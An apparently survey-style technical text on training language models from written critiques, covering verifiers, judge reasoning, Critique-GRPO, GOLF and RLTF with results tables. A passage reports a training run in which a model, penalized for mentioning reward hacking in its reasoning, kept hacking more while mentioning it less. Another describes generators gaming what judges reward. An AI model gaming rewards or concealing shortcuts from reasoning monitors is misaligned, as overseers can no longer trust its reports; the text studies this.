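The checker found the reasons unsound in about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections. Checking the reasons lowered the average rate of correct rejection across 11 models by 12.3 points. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave sound reasons when it rejected a proof, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs.

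Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier using GRPO, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts' analyses. Their checker is given the expert's analysis, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier it can penalize missed faults as well as invented ones. This requires an expert analysis for every training proof, and they collected about 2,000. Most of those proofs contained errors, which would have taught the verifier to reject too readily, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples.

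### Satisfying the critic without improving

A critic that judges for bad reasons does the most harm when a generator trains against it, because the generator learns whatever the critic actually rewards. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold. A judge that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points gives the right verdict, but a generator trained on such verdicts may learn to use bullet points.

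Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, chose the better answer about equally often on one test, 74.1 and 74.7 per cent of the time. But the reasons behind their correct verdicts were unsound in 40 per cent of cases for Qwen3-14B and 59 per cent for RRM-32B. When the same generator was trained with each judge, the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the generator kept improving under Qwen3-14B but got much worse under RRM-32B. The judges differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't prove that the unsound reasons caused the decline. It does show that neither a judge's accuracy nor a rising reward is enough to tell whether training is working.

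Lai and colleagues propose giving a judge a reward of 1 only if both its verdict and its reasons are right. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent, while their method lowered it to 29.2 per cent. The two methods produced similar accuracy, at 75.5 and 76.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the trained model's reasons matched them, so some of the improvement could come from learning to imitate Gemini's reasoning. It is harder to explain in this way why the generators trained with these judges also improved.

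Other methods differ mainly in where they get their standard for a good reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the judge's reasons with human ones and multiplies the verdict reward by average precision, which is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons first. Suppose people gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If its first and third match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If its second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need human reasons. It samples several judgments with the same correct verdict, assesses how well each justification supports that verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the stronger justifications. *RightDiff* (2026) rewards a judge for identifying the right differences between two answers before it compares them.

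Scoring what a model writes about its decisions can also backfire. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of it in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

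Anyone monitoring that model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behavior got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

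The designer therefore has to decide which part of the output to score. DeepSeekMath-V2 scores the analysis in the verifier's final response, whose claims the meta-verifier can check against the proof. Written reasoning, by contrast, is useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and scoring its wording can train the model to change that evidence. The same risk applies to R-Align if people read a judge's stated reasons as an account of how it decided, because the judge could learn to write about sympathy while still choosing responses for their bullet points.

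An analysis that reports no faults would also get full marks from DeepSeek's meta-verifier. The other factor in the reward discourages this by comparing the verifier's score with an independent score for the proof. Google's penalty had no comparable check on the reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty just by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

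## Critiques added to reinforcement learning: Critique-GRPO

DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its critic's written critiques, but its generator still learns from a numerical score. Critique-GRPO uses written critiques in the generator's reinforcement learning. When all of the generator's answers to a question are wrong, the generator revises them using the critiques, and Critique-GRPO adds a good revision to the group of answers used for GRPO training.

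### Where training on scores alone stalled

Zhang and colleagues first looked for the limits of reward-only training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 4,000 mathematics questions. Its accuracy on validation questions levelled off at 45 to 46 per cent after about 120 training steps. Using eight times as many questions or continuing to 420 steps made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, also levelled off, at 65 to 67 per cent.

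After training, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions, or about 1,160 of them. Not all of these were beyond the model's ability, since a model that solves a question 5 per cent of the time fails four times in a row 81 per cent of the time. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the trained models were learning to catch their own mistakes. They used GPT-4o to look for six habits in correct answers to problems that the models had failed before training. Planning habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, contributed most often to these answers, and backtracking contributed little. This evidence is weaker because it depends on GPT-4o's assessment of what helped and on fewer than 90 problems per test.

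### Three critiques of the same failures

In the next experiment, the trained models received critiques of their failed answers and revised each answer once. The experiment compared the three kinds of critique described earlier: a bare "incorrect", "incorrect" plus the known answer, and a step-by-step assessment by GPT-4o. The table shows how many of the unsolved questions got at least one correct revision.

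| Trained model | Questions unsolved in four tries | Rescued by "incorrect" | Rescued by "incorrect" and the answer | Rescued by step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

The bare statement may have helped no more than another try would have. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no comparison in which the models simply answered again. Giving the models the answer hardly helped either, which means they seldom copied it into a revision.

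The step-by-step critiques were far more useful, but besides locating errors, they could also give parts of the solution. GPT-4o's prompt included the known answer, and the researchers discarded any critique whose verdict contradicted it. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the critique includes the correct formula and the final result.

The same example shows that a revision can count as a rescue even when its reasoning is wrong. The question asks for the cosine of the angle at the tip of a cone containing a sphere. The revised solution repeats the original mistake and again finds that the tangent of half the angle is 1. Its last line instead uses 3/4, which is the correct value but doesn't follow from anything in the solution, and arrives at the correct answer of 7/25. A checker that compares final answers would still give this revision a score of 1.

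### The algorithm

Critique-GRPO builds this kind of revision into training. With the settings of the main experiments, each question goes through five steps.

1. The generator writes seven answers.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 or 0. GPT-4o writes a critique of each answer, and has to write another if its verdict disagrees with the score.
3. If all seven answers are wrong, the generator revises each of them with its critique in view. If any answer is right, this step is skipped to save computation.
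4. The program scores the refinements, and the trainer keeps one. It takes a correct one if there is any and a random one otherwise.
5. The trainer computes the advantages of the first answers and the refinement against their common mean, then updates the weights.

As in ILF, the update pairs the refinement with the question alone.

In the explanation of GRPO, all eight answers in the example group were wrong, so every advantage was zero. Adding one correct refinement raises the mean score to 1/9, or 0.11. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of 0 − 0.11 = −0.11, and the refinement has 1 − 0.11 = +0.89. With seven wrong answers, as in the experiments, the advantages are −0.125 and +0.875. The objective also averages the first answers and the refinements separately before adding the two averages, so one refinement carries as much weight as all the first answers together.

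If no refinement is correct, the scores are still all zero and the generator learns nothing. This conflicts with the paper's description of the method as penalizing wrong refinements, because a penalty requires a correct answer in the group, and step 3 rules that out when the trainer keeps only one refinement. Unlike the main text, the pseudocode in the appendix refines every answer, whether or not the group contains a correct one.

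### More weight for unfamiliar tokens

The generator wrote the refinement with help, so without the critique it may find some of the tokens very unlikely. These are often the tokens that matter, such as the first words of a method it would not have tried. Critique-GRPO strengthens their effect with a shaping function that it takes from LUFFY, a method for learning from expert solutions. If the generator currently gives a token probability p, the trainer replaces p in the objective with

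shaped value = p / (p + 0.1)

Differentiating this shows that training pushes up the token's log-probability with strength 0.1p / (p + 0.1)². Without shaping, the strength would be p.

| Current probability of the token | Push without shaping | Push with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Shaping makes the training update about eight times as strong for a token with a probability of 1 per cent, and cuts it to a tenth for a token with a probability of 90 per cent. The shaped update is strongest at a probability of 10 per cent, so training concentrates on tokens to which the generator gives a low but not negligible probability.

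Learning from unfamiliar text can also destabilize a model. Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of first answers to refinements from 1:1 to 7:1. Performance deteriorated later in training at the lower ratios, and they settled on 7:1. They also dropped the KL penalty to allow larger changes.

### Results, and two small tests

The main evaluation covers five sets of mathematics problems and three of science and general knowledge, and the paper's headline figures are averages over all eight. AMC 2023 has only 40 questions and AIME 2024 only 30, so a single question changes the score on those sets by 2.5 or 3.3 points. The table therefore also gives the average over the six larger sets. "Simpler GRPO" leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

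| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: all eight | Six larger | Qwen3-8B: all eight | Six larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 34.7 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Simpler GRPO | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 48.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the answer | 45.3 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Critique-GRPO, step by step | 47.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | 65.0 |

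Averaged over all eight test sets, step-by-step critiques beat the better reward-only method by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B. On the six larger sets, the average lead falls to 1.0 and 1.7 points. Nine extra correct answers on AMC and two on AIME account for more than four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant, but they report each method's best result during training, which makes the table more likely to include high scores due to chance on small sets.

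The evidence that critiques help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help. Both generators did better with richer critiques, and Critique-GRPO also beat ordinary GRPO with Llama-3.2-3B (29.9 against 24.8) and Qwen3-32B (77.6 against 73.7). Reversing the critiques' verdicts, so that right answers were marked wrong and wrong answers right, made training unstable and lowered performance, which shows that the generator was responding to the critiques' content.

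Refining during training also worked better than refining afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO before fine-tuning it on corrected versions of its remaining failures, it averaged 43.2 on the six larger sets, 2.7 points below Critique-GRPO.

### Where the gain comes from

An ablation rebuilds a method piece by piece to show what each part contributes. Zhang and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B with step-by-step critiques.

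| Version | All eight sets | Change | Six larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 | – | 45.0 |
| KL penalty removed | 42.7 | +1.5 | 48.0 |
| One random refinement added | 43.3 | +0.6 | 46.7 |
| Correct refinements preferred | 44.0 | +0.7 | 48.3 |
| Shaping function added | 47.1 | +3.1 | 49.0 |

The second row has the same scores as the simpler GRPO in the previous table, so the remaining 4.4 points come from Critique-GRPO. Only 0.6 of those points came from adding the critiques. On the six larger sets, adding a random refinement made the model worse, which is understandable since many of them are wrong. Preferring correct refinements more than made up for the loss.

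Shaping brought by far the largest gain, but it can't replace the refinements, because it acts only on them. Critique-GRPO averaged 44.6 when it used selection and shaping but its critiques were just the bare "incorrect" message, which carries almost no information. Informative critiques with selection but no shaping averaged 44.0. The average was 47.1 with both informative critiques and shaping, and 42.7 with neither. Critiques and shaping therefore seem to work best together, because the critique leads the generator to an answer it would rarely have written and shaping helps it learn the unfamiliar parts. However, these are single runs, and seven of the AMC questions account for most of the 3.1 points that shaping added.

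Extra attempts could also explain part of the gain. Critique-GRPO trains on at most eight answers per question, the same number as its GRPO baseline, but it generates more. When all seven initial answers are wrong, it generates seven refinements and picks the best one. The paper has no comparison with a GRPO run that samples 14 answers.

### GPT-4o and the other critics

The comparison with GRPO is also uneven because GPT-4o wrote the main critiques. Both methods used known answers to score attempts, but only Critique-GRPO had another model explain mistakes and sometimes give the correct approach. Zhang and colleagues say they did not use GPT-4o to pass on expert knowledge and that its critiques contain no expert demonstrations. The cone example shows, though, that a critique can be very close to a worked solution.

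Results with other critics suggest that GPT-4o was not essential. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, critiques from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights gave an average of 46.8, close to GPT-4o's 47.1. DeepCritic, which has only 7 billion weights but was trained to critique mathematics, did best at 48.0. It also had the largest lead over the simpler GRPO on the six larger sets, at 2.1 points.

In the run the paper highlights, Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers and averaged 68.1, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic. But an appendix explains that Qwen3-8B saw the known answers while writing those critiques, so its self-critique had an outside check. The 16.7-point gain on AIME 2024 reported in the abstract amounts to five questions. On AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts at each question, the lead over GRPO was 3.4 points.

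In a second run, Qwen3-8B critiqued its work without reference answers, and its own verdicts supplied the scores, so the training had no outside check. It averaged 66.1, which is 2 points less than with the answers but still 1.6 more than the simpler GRPO. However, Zhang and colleagues still relied on known answers when they used test performance to choose which result to report. A model that trains on its own verdicts can start to get worse, and without known answers a developer would not know when to stop training.

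Critique-GRPO seems to add little training compute. For 300 steps, compute use rose from 240 to 245 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-7B and from 296 to 315 for Qwen3-8B. These figures leave out the compute used to write the critiques, because GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's computers.

### Why locating an error narrows the search

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect critiques to help, adapted from *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Knowing the first wrong step makes the search grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of steps. For example, suppose a solution has three steps with four options each, labelled A to D. There are 4³ = 64 possible solutions, and the right one is B-D-A.

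| Attempt | Critique | Solutions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A-A-A | First error at step 1 | 48 |
| B-A-A | First error at step 2 | 12 |
| B-B-A | First error at step 2 | 8 |
| B-C-A | First error at step 2 | 4 |
| B-D-A | Correct | 1 |

The second critique rules out the most candidates. It confirms that the solution starts with B, which removes all 32 candidates starting with C or D, and it removes the four that start with B-A. A score of 0 rules out only the solution just tried, so with scores alone, 60 candidates would remain after the same four failures.

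With S options at each of L steps, the number of attempts grows as S^L for scores, S × L for error locations and L for corrections.

The transfer eluder dimension generalizes this count. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, for every attempt, there are two theories about the task that fit all the earlier feedback but predict different scores for it.

The proof needs several assumptions:

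- The true theory is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out what score each theory predicts for an answer.
- The learner can tell when a comment contradicts a theory.
- The comments are unbiased, meaning that on average no other theory fits them better than the true one.

A critic can make random mistakes and still meet the last condition, but not if it regularly blames a correct step. The exponential-to-linear example also assumes a fixed number of steps, a finite list of options and a single correct solution, whereas real mathematics problems usually have many.

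Critique-GRPO also doesn't carry out the search that the theory describes. The learner in the example remembers every critique and rules out solutions over several attempts. In Critique-GRPO, the generator revises each failed answer once, using one critique. The theory supports the general idea that locating errors helps, but we can't use it to predict how large the gain in training should be. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* notes that nobody can directly estimate the dimension for a language model, and its experiments, on Battleship and Minesweeper, leave the model's weights unchanged.

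### GOLF: learning from a whole group of failures

Critique-GRPO revises each failed answer separately, even though one attempt may contain a step that another lacks. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced GOLF in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. GOLF gives the generator all the failed answers and their critiques in one prompt, with an instruction to combine the useful parts.

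A preliminary test used 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques, and the generator wrote four revisions per problem.

| Feedback on the failed answer | Problems solved at least once | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 0% | 0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| A critique | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Both | 30.4% | 17.6% |

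Other failed attempts helped the generator even without an explanation of what was wrong with them. They helped less when it already had a critique, letting it solve 14 more problems out of 500.

GOLF samples eight answers and then eight refinements from the pooled prompt. If all eight first answers fail and at least one refinement succeeds, a successful refinement replaces one of the failures, which gives the same advantages as in Critique-GRPO. GOLF also uses the same kind of shaping function as Critique-GRPO. To improve later refinements, it trains the generator on the refinement task too, with a separate baseline for the eight refinements.

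Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on mathematics and open-ended tasks. The mathematics results below are averages across two AIME competitions and AMC 2023, with eight attempts per question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| Critique-GRPO | 52.6 | 57.0 |
| GOLF | 54.8 | 60.3 |

Critique-GRPO performed about as well as GRPO here. The critiques in this version gave only the known answer, without GPT-4o's explanations, so the result does not contradict the main results of Zhang and colleagues. It does suggest that revealing the answer adds little to reward-only training. GOLF used the same kind of critique and still scored about 3 points higher than GRPO, so its gain more likely came from pooling attempts and training the model to refine its answers.

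For conversation and writing, Qwen3-235B supplied both the critiques and the scores during training, and GPT-4o judged the finished models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2 with GOLF and 40.9 with Critique-GRPO, although nearly half of that gap comes from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 69.3 with GOLF and 67.0 with Critique-GRPO.

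Huang and colleagues ran a control for extra attempts, which the Critique-GRPO paper lacks. On five measures of conversation and writing, doubling GRPO's sample to 16 answers raised Llama's average from 38.8 to 41.1, while GOLF reached 49.6 with eight answers and eight refinements. More sampling therefore explains only a small part of GOLF's lead.

Removing either kind of feedback lowered GOLF's average score. With Llama, the full method averaged 48.8 on the four measures available for every version. The average fell to 42.9 when each refinement used only one attempt and its critique, and to 39.6 when the generator saw the pooled attempts without critiques.

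The way refinements were used in training made an even larger difference. On the five measures, GOLF averaged 49.6 when it added refinements only to groups with low scores, but 36.0 when it added the best refinement to every group. Replacing the reinforcement learning step with supervised fine-tuning on the refinements gave an average of 36.1. These last two versions did worse than ordinary GRPO, even though they used the same source of critiques as the full method.

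## Training with feedback that is absent in use: RLTF

In the GOLF experiments, how refinements entered training determined whether performance clearly improved or declined. Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), which Song and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, mostly addresses this question. It is designed for cases where the critic is available only during training.

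The simplest way to train with a critic is to let the generator answer, read the critique and answer again, and to reward both answers:

multi-turn objective = average of (score of first attempt + score of refinement)

Users, however, benefit only from

first-attempt objective = average score of an answer written from the task alone

A generator that solves 40 per cent of problems at first and 80 per cent after a critique scores 1.2 on the multi-turn objective. A generator that solves 60 per cent both times gets the same score, though it is much more useful when no critic is available.

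Song and colleagues found a large gap of this kind when they used GRPO to train Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on the multi-turn objective. On Shortest Path, a grid route-finding puzzle, the trained model solved 38.4 per cent of test puzzles at the first attempt and 83.6 per cent after a critique. Ordinary GRPO, without critiques, reached 38.5 per cent. On Knights and Knaves, where the solver works out which characters are lying, the multi-turn model rose from 35.2 per cent at the first attempt to 63.6 per cent after a critique, while ordinary GRPO reached 37.3 per cent at the first attempt. The multi-turn model had learned to revise its answers after a critique, but its first attempts were no better than those of the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

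### Training the first attempt on the refinement

The first of RLTF's two methods, RLTF-SD (for self-distillation), works as follows.

1. The generator writes eight first attempts at a task.
2. The critic comments on them, and the generator writes a refinement of each with the critique in view.
3. A checker scores the first attempts and the refinements.
4. The trainer makes each refinement more or less likely as an answer to the task alone, depending on its advantage.

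Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers continues at the same time, with a small weight. Unlike ILF, RLTF-SD doesn't discard bad refinements. SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, re-scores the first attempt and doesn't need a second.

The fourth step needs a baseline. The natural choice is GRPO's group mean, here taken over the eight refinements. But if all eight have the same score, the trainer learns nothing from them. When refinements succeed with probability p and the group has N of them, this happens with probability

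p^N + (1 − p)^N

If each refinement has a 90 per cent chance of success, all eight refinements in a group will succeed or all eight will fail in about 43 per cent of groups (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). At 99 per cent success, this rises to 92 per cent. The better the critiques work, the less the generator learns from them, even if its first attempts are still mostly wrong.

RLTF-SD therefore uses the mean score of the first attempts as the baseline:

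advantage of a refinement = its score − mean score of the first attempts

The table compares the two baselines for a group of eight.

| First attempts correct | Refinements correct | Advantage of a correct refinement, refinement baseline | Same, first-attempt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 7 | +0.125 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

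With the first-attempt baseline, correct refinements stop providing a signal only when all the first attempts are correct and there is nothing left to teach. Wrong refinements can also provide a signal, because their advantage is negative when some first attempts are correct (−0.25 in the rows with two correct first attempts). If every first attempt fails, the baseline is zero and a wrong refinement has zero advantage, so RLTF-SD learns only from correct refinements in those groups, as ILF does.

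Song and colleagues also considered subtracting the score of each first attempt from the score of its refinement. This is noisier, and it gives an advantage of zero whenever both answers are correct, even if the generator usually fails the problem.

### Dropping the importance weights

Because the generator writes its refinements with critiques in view, they include too many answers that it would rarely write unaided. The standard correction multiplies each update by an importance weight:

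importance weight = P(refinement, given the task alone) / P(refinement, given the task, first attempt and critique)

Suppose the critique raises the probability of a good new method from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers that of an old mistake from 0.5 to 0.01. The new method gets a weight of 0.02 and the old mistake a weight of 50. These weights make the update correct on average, but one repeat of the old mistake counts 2,500 times as much as one use of the new method, so the updates vary widely from batch to batch.

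The problem is worse for real answers, because the ratios multiply over all their tokens. On problems from AIME 2024, Song and colleagues measured an average log ratio of 0.13 per token, so the critique made a typical token about 14 per cent more likely. Over a whole answer, the log ratio averaged 142, or a factor of roughly 10⁶².

RLTF-SD omits the importance weights. This biases its updates, so on average they no longer point exactly towards the first-attempt objective, but they vary far less. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, training with importance weights was unstable even when the researchers capped them, and the version without weights did best. The bias may even be useful, because with exact weights the average update would be the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts. The critiques could then make learning steadier but could not change its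 direction.

### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modeling), uses the critique itself as training text. The generator sees the task and its own answer and learns to write what the critic wrote. For the averaging program described earlier, it would learn to respond to the faulty code with a comment that it crashes on an empty list. The trainer maximizes

multi-turn objective − λ × average of (−log P(critique, given the task and the answer))

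where λ, set at 0.2, controls how much the prediction counts. The second part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the critique's tokens. It gives the generator something to learn from every answer, including those in all-wrong groups.

Song and colleagues argue that predicting comments improves answers because the same weights are used for both, so learning to recognize a mistake can change the internal representation the model uses to generate answers. They support this with an analysis of early training, when successes are rare.

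If the generator succeeds with probability ε, the trainer needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably determine the sign of even one component of the update. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, the untrained generator solved 0.1 per cent of problems, so the trainer would need about 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts would contain no successes 99 per cent of the time. The few successes may also be too alike to improve more than a small part of the representation. Critiques of failures can improve the rest if they are varied enough.

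The proofs cover a simplified model that keeps learning from answers written by its untrained version. They show that learning to predict critiques changes parts of the representation that scores barely affect, but they don't show that these changes improve the model's answers.

A later experiment with agents suggests that predicting feedback helps only when combined with training on the task. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained a 4-billion-weight model to handle customer-service requests with software tools. The model learned to predict the tools' output rather than a critic's comments. Before this training, it succeeded on 27.2 per cent of tasks, counting the best of four tries. Prediction alone lowered this to 20.1 per cent, and self-distillation alone raised it to 29.4. The two together reached 38.7, ahead of GRPO at 33.3, although only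 GRPO used scores.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes RLTF-FM as a close precedent for its own method, which doesn't train the model directly on the task. Instead, the model learns to write interpretations of its own attempts, which may help it more than being able to reproduce a tool's output.

### Self-feedback after training

Because an RLTF-FM generator has learned to write critiques, it can critique its own answers without the critic. As in SCoRe, there is an outside check only during training. Song and colleagues tested this self-critique with up to five rounds of feedback on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

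The experiment compared critique prediction with training that rewards a self-critique when the refinement after it is correct, much as CTRL rewards a separate critic. In mathematics, that reward alone brought no more improvement from self-feedback than ordinary multi-turn GRPO did. Adding critique prediction made the improvement clearly larger but did not make it last for more rounds, and it still levelled off after a few. The experiment did not compare self-feedback with a majority vote.

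### Results

The critic in the main experiments was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights. The table shows results for first attempts only. The last two rows are scores out of 10 from model judges, and the other rows are percentages correct. The two MATH500 rows show results from training on different problems.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
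| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (17,000 training problems) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (103,000 harder problems) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (17,000 training problems) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
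| WritingBench (many kinds of writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Multi-turn GRPO is the fairer comparison, because it also uses critiques and second attempts. RLTF scored more than twice as high as multi-turn GRPO on two of the three puzzles. With 200 test puzzles of each type, these differences are far too large to be chance. On Shortest Path, Song and colleagues noticed that ordinary GRPO had ended up answering "infeasible" to everything, which is correct only for grids that have no route. A critique naming a legal move helped the generator stop doing this. On Binary Matrix, multi-turn GRPO did almost as well as RLTF. The same weights produce both answers, so skill at revising can carry over to first attempts, but on the other two puzzles it didn't.

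The gains were much smaller in competition mathematics. RLTF beat the better GRPO version on MATH500 by 2.0 to 5.8 points, depending on the method and the training problems. The 3-point lead on AIME amounts to less than one of its 30 problems.

The less a critique still improves the generator's accuracy after training, the more of its help the generator has absorbed. After RLTF-FM training, seeing a critique raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves only from 88.0 to 91.0 per cent, but on MATH500, with the smaller training set, it raised accuracy from 56.7 to 77.1 per cent. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback speeds up learning most when the training and test problems are similar. One program generates all the puzzles of a given kind, so advice such as checking all four directions applies to every grid, whereas correcting a sum in one mathematics problem does little to help with the next.

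Before training, the pattern was reversed. Critiques raised the generator's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6 to 58.3 per cent but left its accuracy on Shortest Path at 3.4 per cent. How much critiques immediately help a model revise its answers is therefore a poor guide to how much training on them will improve its first attempts.

On writing tasks, models trained with RLTF on LitBench's training stories gained about 2 points on that benchmark. They gained less on WritingBench, which includes legal, financial and educational texts, and RLTF-FM led multi-turn GRPO there by only 0.1.

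Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". RLTF-SD then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a second try and a verdict alone can't account for its gains. Multi-turn GRPO's first attempts on Knights and Knaves were about equally good with either kind of feedback, as expected, since that method transfers little from critiques to first attempts. The test doesn't show how much of the critiques' value comes from locating mistakes and how much from supplying solutions.

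### How much the larger critic contributes

The critic had 29 times as many weights as the generator, so some of the improvement may come from the critic's greater ability at the tasks. The critic had no reference answers, but it could solve problems and include the solutions in its critiques. Of the three critiques printed in the paper, one gives the complete route through a grid and another gives the correct final sum.

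The third, from Knights and Knaves, only explains that the generator's argument is circular and suggests ways to test assumptions. The refinement goes through the characters' statements, mentions a "process of elimination" that it never carries out, and then gives the right answer. As with the cone problem in the Critique-GRPO experiments, a checker that looks only at final answers would accept this, and RLTF-SD would train the generator to write it on the first attempt.

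Song and colleagues did not test RLTF with a critic no larger than the generator, nor did they train the generator directly on the critic's own solutions. Both experiments would help to measure the critic's contribution. If training on the critic's solutions had matched RLTF, the critiques would look like an indirect way of copying a stronger model.

Other results suggest that a critic doesn't have to be stronger than the model it critiques. In the Critique-GRPO experiments, a specially trained critic with 7 billion weights did as well as GPT-4o. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used DITTO, a close relative of RLTF-SD, to train an 8-billion-weight model to imitate people in ten tasks, such as negotiating or playing a character. DITTO puts first attempts and refinements into one GRPO group, so they share a baseline. The critic for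 nine of the tasks was GPT-5-nano, a small model that averaged 0.469 on the ten tasks, below the untrained generator's 0.533. Training with GRPO raised the generator's average to 0.678, and training with DITTO raised it to 0.726. The DITTO model beat GPT-5-nano on nine of the ten tasks.

A critic can evidently help a generator that is better at the task than the critic is. But scores alone produced three-quarters of DITTO's gain over the untrained model. GPT-5-nano also judged the test results on most of the tasks that have no known answer, so some of the remaining gain could come from learning GPT-5-nano's preferences. These tasks depend on tone and social judgment, and the result may not hold for puzzles or mathematics, where a critic that can't solve the problem may be unable to find the mistake.

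### Improving a text instead of the weights

Feedback can also improve a system without changing the model's weights. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps the best version so far of a text, which may be a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. A language model uses all the earlier feedback to propose a new version. An evaluator then picks the better of the two and explains its choice. The next round starts from the chosen version, with the explanation added to the feedback.

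The explanations matter here too. In a search for drug-like molecules that bind to six proteins, Feedback Descent reached an average score of 9.91. This fell to 8.17 when the evaluator reported only which molecule was better, and to 7.81 when the researchers shuffled the explanations between molecules. The score with shuffled explanations is lower than the 8.13 from sampling molecules with no feedback.

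Song and colleagues tried to improve the prompt for their untrained Llama generator with Feedback Descent. The generator scored 5.5 per cent on Knights and Knaves and 3.5 per cent on Shortest Path, about the same as with no optimization. On MATH500 it scored 41.5 and 42.4 per cent with the two training sets, well below GRPO.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result for a similar method for improving prompts, a few months before Feedback Descent appeared. It applies to systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step. GEPA runs the system on a few examples and records each step, the scores and any written feedback, such as a list of failed requirements. A language model uses this record to rewrite one of the prompts, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better on those examples. It also keeps every version that does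 best on at least one validation example, so the search does not settle too early on one approach.

The table gives test scores with Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues ran Feedback Descent on four of the six tasks and took the other figures from Agrawal and colleagues.

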